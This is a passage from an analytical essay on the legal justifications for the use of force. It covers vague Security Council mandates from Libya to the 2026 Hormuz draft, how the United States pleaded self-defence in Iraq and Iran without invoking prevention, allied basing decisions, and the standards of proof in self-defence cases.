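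Vague wording also helps a resolution pass. A government that wants a few air patrols and one that wants a new regime can both accept a promise to protect civilians. If they had to settle their disagreement first, the draft might fall short of the nine votes it needs or be vetoed, and in a crisis there may be no time to negotiate. Before the Council voted on a force for Gaza in November 2025, the American delegate acknowledged colleagues' complaints that the text was unclear, but told them that a vote against it was "a vote to return to war". The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025) records that many members shared Panama's view that the perfect is the enemy of the good.

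### Libya, 2011

In February 2011 Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters, and an uprising spread. By the middle of March his troops were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. Alain Juppé, the French foreign minister, told the Security Council that it might have only hours left to act. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya*, 2011).

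The resolution imposed a no-fly zone. Its fourth paragraph went further and let states take "all necessary measures" to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", including Benghazi, but it ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form". In the text reproduced by FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, this power applied "notwithstanding" a paragraph of the arms embargo that the Council had imposed on Libya in February.

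The ban on occupation reassured hesitant supporters. Lebanon's ambassador promised that foreigners would not occupy an inch of Libya, and Nigeria's welcomed the same limit. Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or how far they would go. China's ambassador had also asked questions and received no answers, but because the Arab League and the African Union wanted action, he did not veto the text. Brazil objected that the resolution went beyond the no-fly zone the Arab League had requested. The German ambassador said that Gaddafi had to give up power immediately, but Germany abstained because it feared heavy loss of life and a long war.

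French aircraft destroyed government vehicles outside Benghazi on 19 March, while American and British missiles hit Libya's air defences. NATO took command at the end of the month, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Sweden joined its operation. In April Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers to the rebels. In June France admitted dropping weapons to rebels in the western mountains. The rebels took Tripoli in August, and NATO kept bombing for two more months as the rebels fought for the last loyalist towns. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of Sirte, and rebels found and killed him. NATO ended its campaign on 31 October.

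President Barack Obama, the British prime minister, David Cameron, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, had written in a joint newspaper article in April that their mandate was to protect civilians and not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations as long as he held power. Gaddafi had announced a ceasefire the day after the vote, but his troops had kept attacking. On this argument, no promise of his could make civilians safe, so the headquarters that directed the attacks was a lawful target anywhere in Libya, and defeating his army was a "necessary" measure. The resolution gave the argument some support because it mentioned Benghazi only as an example, had no end date, and banned an occupation but not help to the rebels.

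South Africa had voted for the resolution, but in June its president, Jacob Zuma, said NATO was abusing it to pursue regime change and assassination. Russia, China and Brazil likewise objected that a mandate to protect civilians did not let outsiders choose a side in a civil war. The resolution's first demand was a ceasefire. In April Gaddafi accepted an African Union plan for one, but the rebels rejected it because it did not require him to leave. The critics thought NATO should have pressed the rebels to negotiate, which they had little reason to do while NATO was bombing Gaddafi's forces.

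The intervening states' argument that bombing was necessary to protect civilians is strongest for the spring, when government forces were shelling the besieged city of Misrata. By the autumn the rebels were besieging Sirte, and the civilians inside were in danger mainly from the rebels, whom NATO was helping. The resolution protected civilians under threat of attack, whoever the attacker was, so using necessity to justify further bombing in support of the rebels amounted to arguing for helping them win the war.

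The Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons investigated the Libya campaign and published its report on 14 September 2016 (UK Parliament, *Libya*, 2015). It found that a limited intervention to protect civilians had turned into an "opportunist policy of regime change" (Forces News, *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*). It also concluded that the government had not based its decision to intervene on accurate intelligence and had overstated the threat to civilians (The Conversation, *David Cameron escapes parliament just as a committee blames him*). The committee reasoned that if the main aim was to save Benghazi, the coalition had achieved it in less than 24 hours and could then have paused for diplomacy. General David Richards, a former head of Britain's armed forces, told the committee that protecting civilians had turned almost unavoidably into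 regime change.

The Foreign Office replied that Britain had stayed within the mandate throughout. The committee was judging policy and had no power to rule on the law, and its point about 24 hours assumes that protecting Benghazi was the resolution's only purpose, which it was not. Its evidence about how ministers made decisions is more damaging, because if they never decided when civilians would be safe enough to stop, they could not have been checking whether each new step was needed to protect civilians.

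The ban on occupation did affect what states did. Small teams of foreign advisers and special forces worked with the rebels, but no government sent an army. States kept to this explicit limit much more closely than to the mandate's general purpose, perhaps because anyone could see whether a state had crossed it.

### Kosovo and Islamic State

The Council had at least authorized force in Libya. Before NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, the Council had only called the situation in Kosovo a threat to peace, made demands on the Yugoslav government, and said it would consider further measures if the government did not comply. Some NATO members argued that they were enforcing those demands and so carrying out the Council's will. Lawyers call this implied authorization, and the United States and Britain made a related argument in 2003 when they invoked old resolutions to justify invading Iraq. After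 the bombing of Yugoslavia began, Russia proposed that the Council condemn it and lost by twelve votes to three. Supporters of the war took the result as a sign of approval, but voting down a condemnation does not authorize force.

Implied authorization also gives permanent members reason to distrust milder resolutions. If states can later treat a demand as permission to enforce it, a member that opposes force has to consider vetoing the demand.

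The Council used ambiguity more deliberately in Resolution 2249, which it adopted unanimously on 20 November 2015, a week after Islamic State's attacks in Paris. The resolution "calls upon" capable states to take "all necessary measures" against the group in the parts of Syria and Iraq that it controlled. The Council usually uses the phrase "all necessary measures" to authorize force, but here it did not say that it "authorizes" or "decides" anything, did not invoke Chapter VII, and told states to comply with the Charter. States therefore still needed another legal basis for using force. Russia could cite the Syrian government's consent, and the United States, Britain and France could cite self-defence, which Syria disputed. The resolution nevertheless made air strikes easier to defend. Cameron cited it when he asked parliament to approve strikes in Syria, which parliament did on 2 December,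 and Britain then mentioned it alongside self-defence in its Article 51 letter.

### Did Libya cause the vetoes on Syria?

By October 2011 Syria's government had killed well over two thousand people while suppressing protests. European members of the Council proposed a resolution condemning the crackdown and warning that the Council might consider non-military measures after thirty days. Nine members voted for it on 4 October, but Russia and China vetoed it, and Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya.

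There are good reasons to think Russia would have vetoed the draft anyway. Syria was an old ally that bought Russian weapons and housed Russia's only naval facility in the Mediterranean. Russia and China had also vetoed drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, neither of which would have authorized force. Two weeks after the Libya vote, Sun (2011) warned in *China's Acquiescence on UNSCR 1973* that China had not changed its principle of non-interference. On that view, the Syria vetoes were a return to normal after an exceptional abstention on Libya.

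A second vote, in February 2012, helps distinguish between the explanations. The new draft supported an Arab League plan for Syria and stated that nothing in it authorized force. India and South Africa, which had abstained in October, voted in favour. The draft won thirteen votes, but Russia and China vetoed this one too. If Russia had mainly feared another loosely worded mandate, the disclaimer should have eased that fear. A defender of the Libya explanation can answer that Russia no longer trusted any wording, but then it is hard to imagine a vote that would count against the explanation.

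China's position is harder to explain. It had less at stake in Syria than Russia did, and the University of Hong Kong's *China's Puzzling Diplomacy* notes that China let through a no-fly zone over Libya but vetoed weaker texts on Syria. In 2011 it cited the Arab League's wishes as a reason not to block Resolution 1973, yet in 2012 it vetoed the Arab League's own plan. *China's Veto in the UNSC*, from chinamenanewsletter, says that Moscow and Beijing both immediately regretted their abstentions on Libya. That regret may well have changed China's vote. Russia already wanted to cast a veto, and Libya probably mainly made that veto easier to defend politically, since governments with no stake in Syria's survival shared Russia's complaint.

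In November 2011 Brazil responded to the complaint by proposing a principle of "responsibility while protecting" to accompany the "responsibility to protect". The latter is the idea that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Under Brazil's proposal, states would use force only after peaceful means had failed, keep it strictly within the mandate, and report to the Council, which would monitor how they interpreted its resolutions. Western governments feared that having to exhaust every peaceful step first would cause fatal delays. Brazil soon stopped promoting the idea, and the Council never adopted it.

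### Force mandates in 2025 and 2026

A time limit changes whose consent is needed to continue a mandate. Resolution 1973 had no end date, so only another resolution could end it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that. Extending a mandate that expires also takes a new resolution, which Russia or China can veto. Bahrain's first Hormuz draft had no end date, while the mandates for Haiti and Gaza have one.

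| Text | What it allowed | Main limits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, Resolution 2793 (September 2025) | Operations to "neutralize, isolate and deter" gangs | 12 months; 5,550 personnel | 12 for, 3 abstentions |
| Gaza, Resolution 2803 (November 2025) | "All necessary measures" to carry out the force's mandate | Until 31 December 2027 | 13 for, 2 abstentions |
| Hormuz, final draft (April 2026) | Encouraged "defensive" efforts; no authorization | Applied only to the strait; not to count as customary law | 11 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions (vetoed) |
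| Haiti, Resolution 2829 (September 2026) | Renewed the force | Six months | 12 for, 3 abstentions |

Some of these limits predate Libya. In 2008, when the Council let navies pursue pirates into Somali waters, it set a six-month term and said that the permission created no customary law. The recent limits also restrict time and place more than the amount of force. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025) reports Denmark's remark that the Council rarely tells a force to "neutralize" anyone. Russia called the Haiti mandate unrestricted and suggested that Washington might find a "creative way" to link it to military action near Venezuela. When American forces raided Venezuela three months later, Washington called the raid law enforcement instead. The mandate's renewal lasts only until 31 March 2027, according to Xinhua's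 *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026), so the force's supporters must soon seek another.

Russia and China invoked Libya when they vetoed the Hormuz draft. In *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia after the UNSC Vote*, the Russian ambassador said that the "loose and expansive interpretation" of Resolution 1973 had exhausted Russia's trust. Colombia and France had asked for a clause requiring states to obey the laws of war, and he argued that nobody would need such a clause unless they meant to use force. Fu (2026) warned in *Explanation of Vote by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN* against providing a "legal veneer" for unauthorized operations.

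Both countries had nevertheless allowed a resolution authorizing "all necessary measures" in Gaza less than five months earlier, although China called that text "vague and unclear". They had other objections to the Hormuz draft, above all that it blamed Iran without mentioning the American and Israeli attack. Lowy Institute's *Iran crisis puts China’s UN diplomacy to the test* adds that President Trump's threats to destroy Iran increased China's fear of regime change. This suggests that vague wording alone does not lead to a veto. Haiti's government had asked for help, and Arab governments had endorsed the plan for Gaza. The Hormuz draft, however, was aimed at a government that the United States was already bombing, which made Libya a much closer precedent.

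Nebenzia also told the Gulf states that they did not need a resolution to protect their ships, because Article 51 gives a right of self-defence "virtually under any circumstances". His reading was very broad, though he had just criticized the American one. If governments no longer trust each other with mandates, those that want to use force have more reason to claim self-defence, which requires no vote.

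## Why do governments fighting preventive wars seldom plead prevention?

A government can claim self-defence without a vote in the Security Council, but the claim is hard to make when the danger may be years away. Israel came close to making it after bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Council unanimously condemned the raid. In 2002 the United States announced that it would still act against such dangers. But when it invaded Iraq in 2003 and bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026, it never told the Council that it was fighting a preventive war.

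### The strategy of 2002

President George W. Bush sent Congress a new National Security Strategy on 20 September 2002. According to PBS's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002), its doctrine would support his campaign for possible action against Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein. In *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, the White House accepted that the law lets states forestall an imminent attack. Lawyers had usually judged imminence by whether armies and air forces were visibly preparing to strike. The administration wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who would give no such sign.

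The 2002 US National Security Strategy named rogue states and terrorists as enemies. It argued that deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union because Soviet leaders avoided risks, but that the rulers of rogue states would gamble with their people's lives. They might also use weapons that they could hide and deliver without warning. The United States would therefore act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

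The administration kept the word "imminent" but removed most of its meaning. It reasoned that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of waiting, so a terrible enough weapon could justify attacking a government that had not yet built it. The administration evidently saw the danger of every state claiming the same right, because it warned other nations not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression".

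The State Department lawyers Taft and Buchwald (2003) soon gave the doctrine a narrower reading in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*. They wrote that a state may not strike another merely because the other might someday be able and willing to attack it. But they thought few people would criticize a strike on an enemy's weapons programme during an ongoing war. American lawyers went on to present the conflicts with both Iraq and Iran as wars that had never ended.

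### Reviving a resolution from 1990

When the invasion of Iraq began, the United States told the UN Security Council that existing resolutions authorized it. The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 20 March 2003* (2003) contains one sentence about defending the United States and does not mention Article 51.

1. In November 1990 the Council, in Resolution 678, authorized "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
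2. In April 1991 the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction. The ceasefire suspended the authority to use force without ending it.
3. A "material", or sufficiently serious, breach of those terms removes the basis for the ceasefire and revives the authority of 1990.
4. In November 2002 the Council unanimously decided, in Resolution 1441, that Iraq was in material breach. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". False declarations and a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach.
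5. Iraq did not take the opportunity, so states could use force again under Resolution 678.

The United States and Britain had already relied on this argument when they bombed Iraq in January 1993 and December 1998. After France opposed the invasion, Taft and Buchwald pointed out that French aircraft had joined the 1993 strikes. The UN Secretary-General at the time of those strikes said that the coalition had a mandate for them.

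The main rebuttal to the last step is that the Council was the natural judge of whether Iraq had wasted its final opportunity, since the Council had imposed the ceasefire. Under Resolution 1441, reports of further breaches would go to the Council "for assessment", and it would meet to "consider the situation". On the American reading, the members only had to hold this meeting, so the war would have had the Council's authorization even if almost all of them had opposed it there.

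The Americans replied that "consider" does not mean "decide". France and Russia had failed to get wording that expressly required a second decision, but the United States had also failed to get its original text, which authorized force in advance. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, wrote in February 2003 that the negotiators had been "deliberate in not specifying who would determine" a breach, according to *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry. When the Council adopted the text, Mexico and Ireland said that force would need another decision, and only the United States said outright that it would not.

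The rebuttal is the stronger argument, because it is odd to conclude that the Council has authorized a war from a text that leaves the question open. Critics also objected that even a revived authority could not cover conquering and occupying a whole country, a limit that President Bush's father had accepted in 1991.

The revival argument had one great advantage over prevention, because the United States had to show only that Iraq had failed to cooperate fully with inspectors, not that it was going to attack somebody. Iraq had been obstructing inspectors for a decade.

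American officials still invoked self-defence when they spoke to Americans. After Resolution 1441, the US Department of Justice advised that an attack would be lawful both under the resolutions and under "the nation's inherent right of self-defense". Bush referred to preemption in his address to the nation on the eve of the war, while his diplomats in New York cited the resolutions.

### Did Britain's lawyers choose the argument?

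Britain was America's most important partner, and its government could not have justified the war with the 2002 strategy. In *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March* (2003), Lord Goldsmith told Prime Minister Tony Blair that a state may act against an imminent attack. He accepted that imminence might mean something different where nuclear weapons are involved, but still required some degree of it. He knew that the Americans wanted a broader right to preempt future dangers, but did not believe that such a right "exists or is recognised in international law". The Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) also held that developing or possessing nuclear weapons is not an armed attack, and cited the condemnation of the Osirak raid.

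American officials wanted to help London, but that does not by itself show that Washington dropped prevention to keep British support. Goldsmith flew to Washington on 10 February and met the national security adviser, the president's counsel and the chief lawyers of the State and Defense Departments. A British diplomat reported that the ease of arranging these meetings showed how much the administration wanted Britain to be able to join.

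A simple version of this story does not fit the dates. The United States and Britain had both used the revival argument in 1998, four years before the United States published its new strategy. In 2003 the two governments still disagreed about who could declare a breach. The Americans said that a breach was an objective fact that any state could assess, a view that Goldsmith had never heard from another government. British law officers had always said that only the Council could assess it. The previous November, Goldsmith had been "not at all optimistic" about fighting without a second resolution. After the Washington meetings he began to change his conclusion, while the Americans kept their view. In a draft on 12 February, his office accepted for the first time that a "reasonable case" could be made for fighting without a second resolution.

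Britain's lawyers ruled out one argument and gave the Americans a reason to emphasize another, which both countries had been using for years. The lawyers had more influence on the diplomacy. Because a second resolution was the safest course for Britain, London, Washington and Madrid drafted one in February and sought votes for several weeks. Taft and Buchwald say the United States wanted it only as a show of resolve.

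Goldsmith acknowledged in his advice of 7 March that a "reasonable case" did not mean he would expect to win in court, and that a court might well find that the Council had to decide again. He also warned Blair that regime change could not be the objective, although Britain could help remove Saddam if disarming Iraq required it. The advice was too uncertain for the people who had to carry out the policy. Admiral Boyce, for the armed forces, and Juliet Wheldon, for the civil service, asked for a plain answer on whether the war would be lawful.

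According to the Iraq Inquiry, Goldsmith concluded on 13 March that the "better view" was that Britain could lawfully fight without another resolution. His office then asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, and a day later Blair's private secretary replied that this was Blair's "unequivocal view". Blair had thus decided a question that British lawyers had long held only the Security Council could decide. The Cabinet received a short public statement of the legal position but never saw Goldsmith's advice of 7 March, which set out arguments on both sides.

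Two days into this process, nobody in London was arguing about whether Iraq was likely to attack Britain. The CESR, a human rights organization that opposed the war, thought the legal case mattered so much because a small coalition could use it to claim that it was entitled to ignore hostile publics almost everywhere. The argument did at least give the British government a basis for war that it could state in public, and Australia used it too. In its *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Australia* (2003), the Australian Mission to the UN said the operation's aim was to make Iraq meet its disarmament obligations.

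### Three versions of the case against Iran

The United States had no old resolution to revive against Iran in 2025, so it had to plead self-defence. It did so in three documents over ten months. It sent the first two to the Security Council, and the third is a statement by Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser.

| | Letter, 27 June 2025 | Letter, 10 March 2026 | Statement, 21 April 2026 |
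|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the US was defending | Israel, and its own security, citizens and interests | Itself and Israel | Itself and Israel, at Israel's request |
| Existing armed conflict | Between Iran and Israel | Between Iran and both countries | Between Iran and both countries, since June 2025 at the latest |
| Imminence | Not mentioned | To be judged by decades of Iranian conduct | Not relied on, but discussed at length |
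| Stated aim | Destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium | Protect US forces, shipping and allies from Iran | Destroy Iran's missiles and navy, and keep it from ever having nuclear weapons |

The first letter, the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), comes closest to pleading prevention. In it, the United States said it had acted to stop Iran "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon", which Iran had not obtained. The Mission argued that it would be catastrophically dangerous to assume Iran would not use such a weapon. That is a reason to fear a future attack, but it does not identify a present one. The Mission even reported that the strike had "advanced vital United States interests", wording it dropped in 2026.

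By then the war was much larger, and officials were offering many reasons for it. D'Alessandra sorts them into rescuing Iranian protesters, changing the regime, and self-defence. President Trump had promised the protesters in January that help was on its way, but the killing peaked a month before the bombing began. In the letter of March 2026 and the April statement, his lawyers relied only on self-defence, the reason that the Charter recognizes, and claimed no legal right to rescue protesters or change Iran's government.

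### Does the case hold up?

The former government lawyer Brian Finucane makes the most detailed criticism. He first objects that the United States can claim to be defending Israel only if there was an armed attack on Israel, and that the Americans never clearly said which attack they meant. Their best candidates are the missile and drone barrages that Iran fired in April and October 2024, which were far too large to dismiss as frontier incidents. But as Finucane notes in Just Security, the first barrage followed a deadly Israeli strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus, and Iran justified the second by citing Israeli attacks on a Hamas official in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon.

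If we assume, in the Americans' favour, that Iran was the aggressor both times, Israel could defend itself in 2024 and its allies could help. But that right does not last indefinitely once the missiles stop, because the requirement of necessity permits force only while it is still needed to meet a danger. The US Mission says that in June 2025 Israel "responded to the threat posed by Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes". Israel had also cited a threat from a weapons programme at Osirak. An ally in collective self-defence has no greater right to use force than the state it is helping, so if Israel's war was preventive, the American part of it was too.

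The State Department tried to get past this difficulty by claiming that the conflict had never ended. Iran, Israel and the United States had signed no peace. They had observed a ceasefire so that diplomats could talk, and all of them, it said, had kept planning for more fighting. There is a sound idea in this, because if every lull cancelled a victim's right of self-defence, an aggressor could attack, pause to rearm and attack again, and the victim would have to rebuild its legal case from scratch each time.

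The facts fit the idea poorly. In June 2025 the Secretary of Defense spoke of "the end of the 12-day war", and in October the State Department listed Iran and Israel among eight wars that Trump had ended. Finucane also found no mention in the department's statement of an Iranian attack on the United States or Israel after June 2025. He cites a framework that the US government published in 2016, under which force that affects the rights of other states must still be necessary and proportionate during an armed conflict.

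A more fundamental problem is that a lull can preserve a right of self-defence only for a state that had one when the lull began. The United States must therefore rely on its position in June 2025 and on a letter about stopping Iran from obtaining a bomb. The revival argument of 2003 was weak at its last step, but it started from a resolution that had authorized force, whereas the argument about Iran starts from prevention.

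The Americans' third claim, made in the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), was that any analysis of imminence must account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", beginning with the embassy seizure of 1979. Finucane answers in Just Security that any right of self-defence arising from the hostage crisis expired long ago, since the two governments settled the crisis and the hostages went home. When American and Iranian forces fought in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, Washington did not cite the 1979 seizure as a justification.

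The best defence of the claim is that past conduct is evidence of what a government would do with a terrible weapon. Six weeks later the State Department added that states develop such weapons in secret, and that policymakers should ask whether they will have another chance to act. It took these factors from principles that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published in 2012. Bethlehem wrote them for attacks by non-state groups, which have no cities or territory to lose, so it is doubtful how far the principles apply to states.

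A government's conduct shows its intentions but is little evidence of when it will attack, since it can be hostile for forty-seven years without being about to strike. The department fell back on the last-chance argument, that a state may have to strike before its enemy obtains the weapon. That would allow a strike on any hostile state with a serious enrichment programme, regardless of the evidence, and the evidence about Iran was disputed. The argument is also almost the same as the reasoning of the 2002 strategy, so the department's lawyers had argued for prevention without pleading it.

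### Who lent bases and ships in 2026

Allies had to decide whether they believed these legal justifications. D'Alessandra explains that a state that helps another commit aggression also breaks international law. A government that lends an airfield for an attack therefore needs its own legal position.

On 19 February 2026, nine days before the war, The Times reported that the British government was blocking the use of Royal Air Force bases for strikes on Iran. The government changed its stance after Iran retaliated against countries in the region, according to *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by the British campaign group Drone Wars. On 1 March the prime minister announced that American aircraft could use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", namely to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers before Iran could fire them at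 its neighbours. In the UK government's *PM statement on Iran* (2026), he based the permission on "the collective self-defence of longstanding friends and allies" and said that Britain was not joining the American strikes.

This legal case was different from the American one, and better, because Iran had attacked Gulf states that had taken no part in the first strikes. Britain told the UN on 9 March that it had the agreement of at least three of them (Orakhelashvili 2026, *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that*). Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* notes that ministers carefully worded their statements to separate the defence of these countries from the war that the United States and Israel had started.

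The distinction was hard to apply in Iran. American B-1B bombers flew their first mission from Fairford, in Gloucestershire, on 10 March. Bombing a launcher that threatened Bahrain could also protect the American forces attacking Iran, and destroying Iran's missiles was the first war aim Washington listed. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) asked whether the Americans were acting under a kind of British licence, since Britain would intercept missiles in the air itself but left the bombing of launch sites to the United States.

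On 20 March ministers extended the permission to strikes on sites from which Iran was attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the UK government's *Statement on the Conflict in the Middle East* (2026). The House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate* (2026) names the bases as Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, and Fairford. In about a month Britain had gone from refusing the use of its bases to letting bombers use them against two kinds of target, and had described each step as defensive.

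France and Germany took a similar position at first. The British prime minister told Parliament on 2 March that both were prepared to support the United States in preventing further Iranian missile and drone attacks. The UK government's *Prime Minister's oral statement on Iran* (2026) does not specify how. But when Trump called on allies to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force, several European leaders made clear that they would not join the war effort. Britain said only that it was working with partners on a plan to protect shipping.

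Spain moved in the opposite direction from Britain. It refused to let the Americans use the bases at Rota and Morón for the war. El Día's *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU* (2026) reported that by 30 March Spain had also closed its airspace to American aircraft taking part. The defence minister, Margarita Robles, answered American complaints in June by saying that Spain would never support military action without the backing of international law, according to EFE's *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval* (2026). Washington was still "disappointed" in July, according to Libertad Digital's *EEUU sigue "decepcionado" con España por el gasto en Defensa* (2026). It hinted that allies who raised their military budgets most would come first for contracts and political access. Washington was also complaining about Spain's defence spending, so one cannot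 tell how much of the threatened penalty was for the bases.

Spain's refusal lasted, but a change of government could end it. In an election debate on 19 November, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez asked his conservative rival, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, whether he regretted backing the war, which Sánchez compared to Iraq. Mamedov (2026), in *Would Spain Again Say No to the Next Major Attack on Iran?*, expects the parties of the right to seek better relations with Trump. When Feijóo's party governed in February 2003, Spain joined the United States and Britain in proposing the second resolution on Iraq. International law on the use of force hardly changed between the two wars, so the change of governing party probably explains more of Spain's shift than the law does.

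### What the American case achieved

There is no sign that the legal argument over Iran changed what the United States did. The letter and the long statement came after the bombing had begun. Lewis and Zengerle (2026), in *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*, note that the statement appeared days before a deadline for Congress to approve the war, which suggests it was aimed at an audience in Washington. The delays before the war had military causes. Finucane writes that Trump held back in January because Israel and American commanders feared that their defences against retaliation were not ready, and that the chance to kill Iran's Supreme Leader reportedly determined the February date.

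The United States also won no partners with its argument that it had been in conflict with Iran for forty-seven years. The governments that helped did so because Iran had fired missiles at its neighbours, and Britain took care not to adopt the American reasoning. In 2003, by contrast, Britain and Australia gave the Security Council much the same argument as the United States. That argument was based on resolutions, so allies could repeat it to their own parliaments, which they could not do with an argument based on a conflict they had not been in.

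Criticism continued after each American document, and some critics cited the United States' own statements. Finucane answered the letter and the statement by citing what the United States had said about Osirak in 1981. He also quoted Trump's announcements of peace to dispute the claim that the war had never stopped. In Britain, the challenge came from the government's own legal advice. The Guardian published Goldsmith's advice in April 2005, a week before a general election, and readers could compare its doubts with the confident statement ministers had given Parliament.

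### A rule that governments go around

The United States had good reasons, unrelated to respect for law, to avoid pleading prevention. A right to prevent future dangers would belong to every state, including its rivals. A preventive claim also rests on a prediction, which is hard to prove to a sceptical Security Council.

Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state that claims a recognized exception to the ban on force confirms the ban, even if the claim is bad. The United States did not ask other states to accept a right of prevention in 2003, 2025 or 2026, so no such right came closer to being law. The arguments it used instead were also less useful than the doctrine of 2002 would have been. The revival argument could be used only against Iraq, the one country on Washington's list that had broken a ceasefire imposed by the Council. The argument from an ongoing conflict requires an earlier conflict,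 so neither argument would help a government that wanted to strike a rival it had never fought.

The arguments governments use in place of prevention may, in one respect, do more harm than an honest plea. When Israel argued openly in 1981 that a state need not wait for a nuclear threat to mature, other governments understood the claim and rejected it. They can more easily leave unchallenged the claim that an old conflict never ended. But many pairs of hostile states have a ceasefire and no peace treaty, and if this argument is valid, any of those states could resume fighting without showing that force is necessary.

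American and British leaders seem to have worked around the rule rather than let respect for it guide their decisions to fight. Had they respected it, they would probably have hesitated when their lawyers had no good argument. Instead, Goldsmith's doubts shrank as the 2003 invasion approached, and in 2026 the Americans began bombing before they explained why. But governments take the trouble to get around the rule because other people care about it, such as an admiral who wants a plain answer before he sends troops or a minister who controls an airfield. Britain's refusal in February 2026 is the clearest case in either war of the law restraining a government, and it ended when Iran's missiles gave Britain a legal reason of its own.

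## What if the facts behind the legal case are secret?

When Britain opened its airfields to American bombers in March 2026, it could point to Iranian missiles that had already hit the Gulf states. But hardly anyone could check whether Iran had been about to attack before the war began. Whether an attack is imminent, and whether anything short of force would stop it, are largely questions of fact, and the state that wants to strike usually holds most of the evidence. It may have good reasons to keep that evidence secret. If it publishes an intercepted phone call, the enemy learns which line to stop using, and if it publishes an informer's report, the informer may be killed. But a government can also give these reasons when its evidence is weak.

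### Who has to prove what

The International Court of Justice (2003) examined American evidence for a self-defence claim with unusual care in the oil platforms case. During the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, in October 1987, and an American warship struck a mine the following April. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms within days of each incident. When Iran sued, the court put the burden of proof on the United States. The judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, because the self-defence claim would fail if the evidence against Iran was insufficient.

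The judges found the United States' evidence insufficient. The United States offered satellite pictures of alleged Iranian launch sites, but the judges thought them too unclear. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the missile's direction. The United States also cited shipping and military publications that blamed Iran. The Court said it did not know where these publications got their information, and that many reports may come from a single source. The evidence about the mine was better, because other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those on a captured Iranian ship. But because both Iran and Iraq were laying mines, the judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

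The United States had asked for some discretion in judging what its security required. The International Court of Justice replied that necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective", which seems to mean that an honest mistake is no excuse. But Iran got no compensation. *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court's summary of the judgment, explains that the Court could hear the case only under a treaty protecting trade between the two countries. The platforms were supplying no such trade when the Americans attacked them.

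The Court never said how strong the evidence had to be. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, distinguishes four standards that international courts have used:

- Prima facie evidence merely points towards the claim.
- A preponderance of evidence makes the claim more likely than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes it substantially more likely than not.
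- Proof beyond reasonable doubt makes it virtually indisputable.

If the judges had thought it 60% likely that Iran laid the mine, the United States would have met the preponderance standard but probably not the clear and convincing one. Green infers that the Court applied the clear and convincing standard. He thinks it was right to, because a bare balance of probabilities is too little to justify a war and a state under attack cannot wait for near certainty. But he argues that in a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the Court used a high standard for some alleged attacks and a lower one for others. A government deciding whether to fight therefore cannot know how much proof a court would later require.

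These standards suit past attacks better than future ones. A better photograph might have settled whether the missile came from Iran, but a future attack may depend on a decision that the enemy's leader has not yet made. A Lawfare post about Iran's nuclear programme stresses how hard it is for intelligence agencies to learn what the Supreme Leader has decided.

Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction*, accepts that such uncertainty will last. He would allow a narrow exception under which force could be lawful without Security Council approval if the government's assessment of the enemy's weapons was objectively reasonable. This is more forgiving than the Court's approach because force based on a reasonable mistake could still be lawful, though sincerity alone would not be enough.

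### Photographs from Cuba and soil from Sudan

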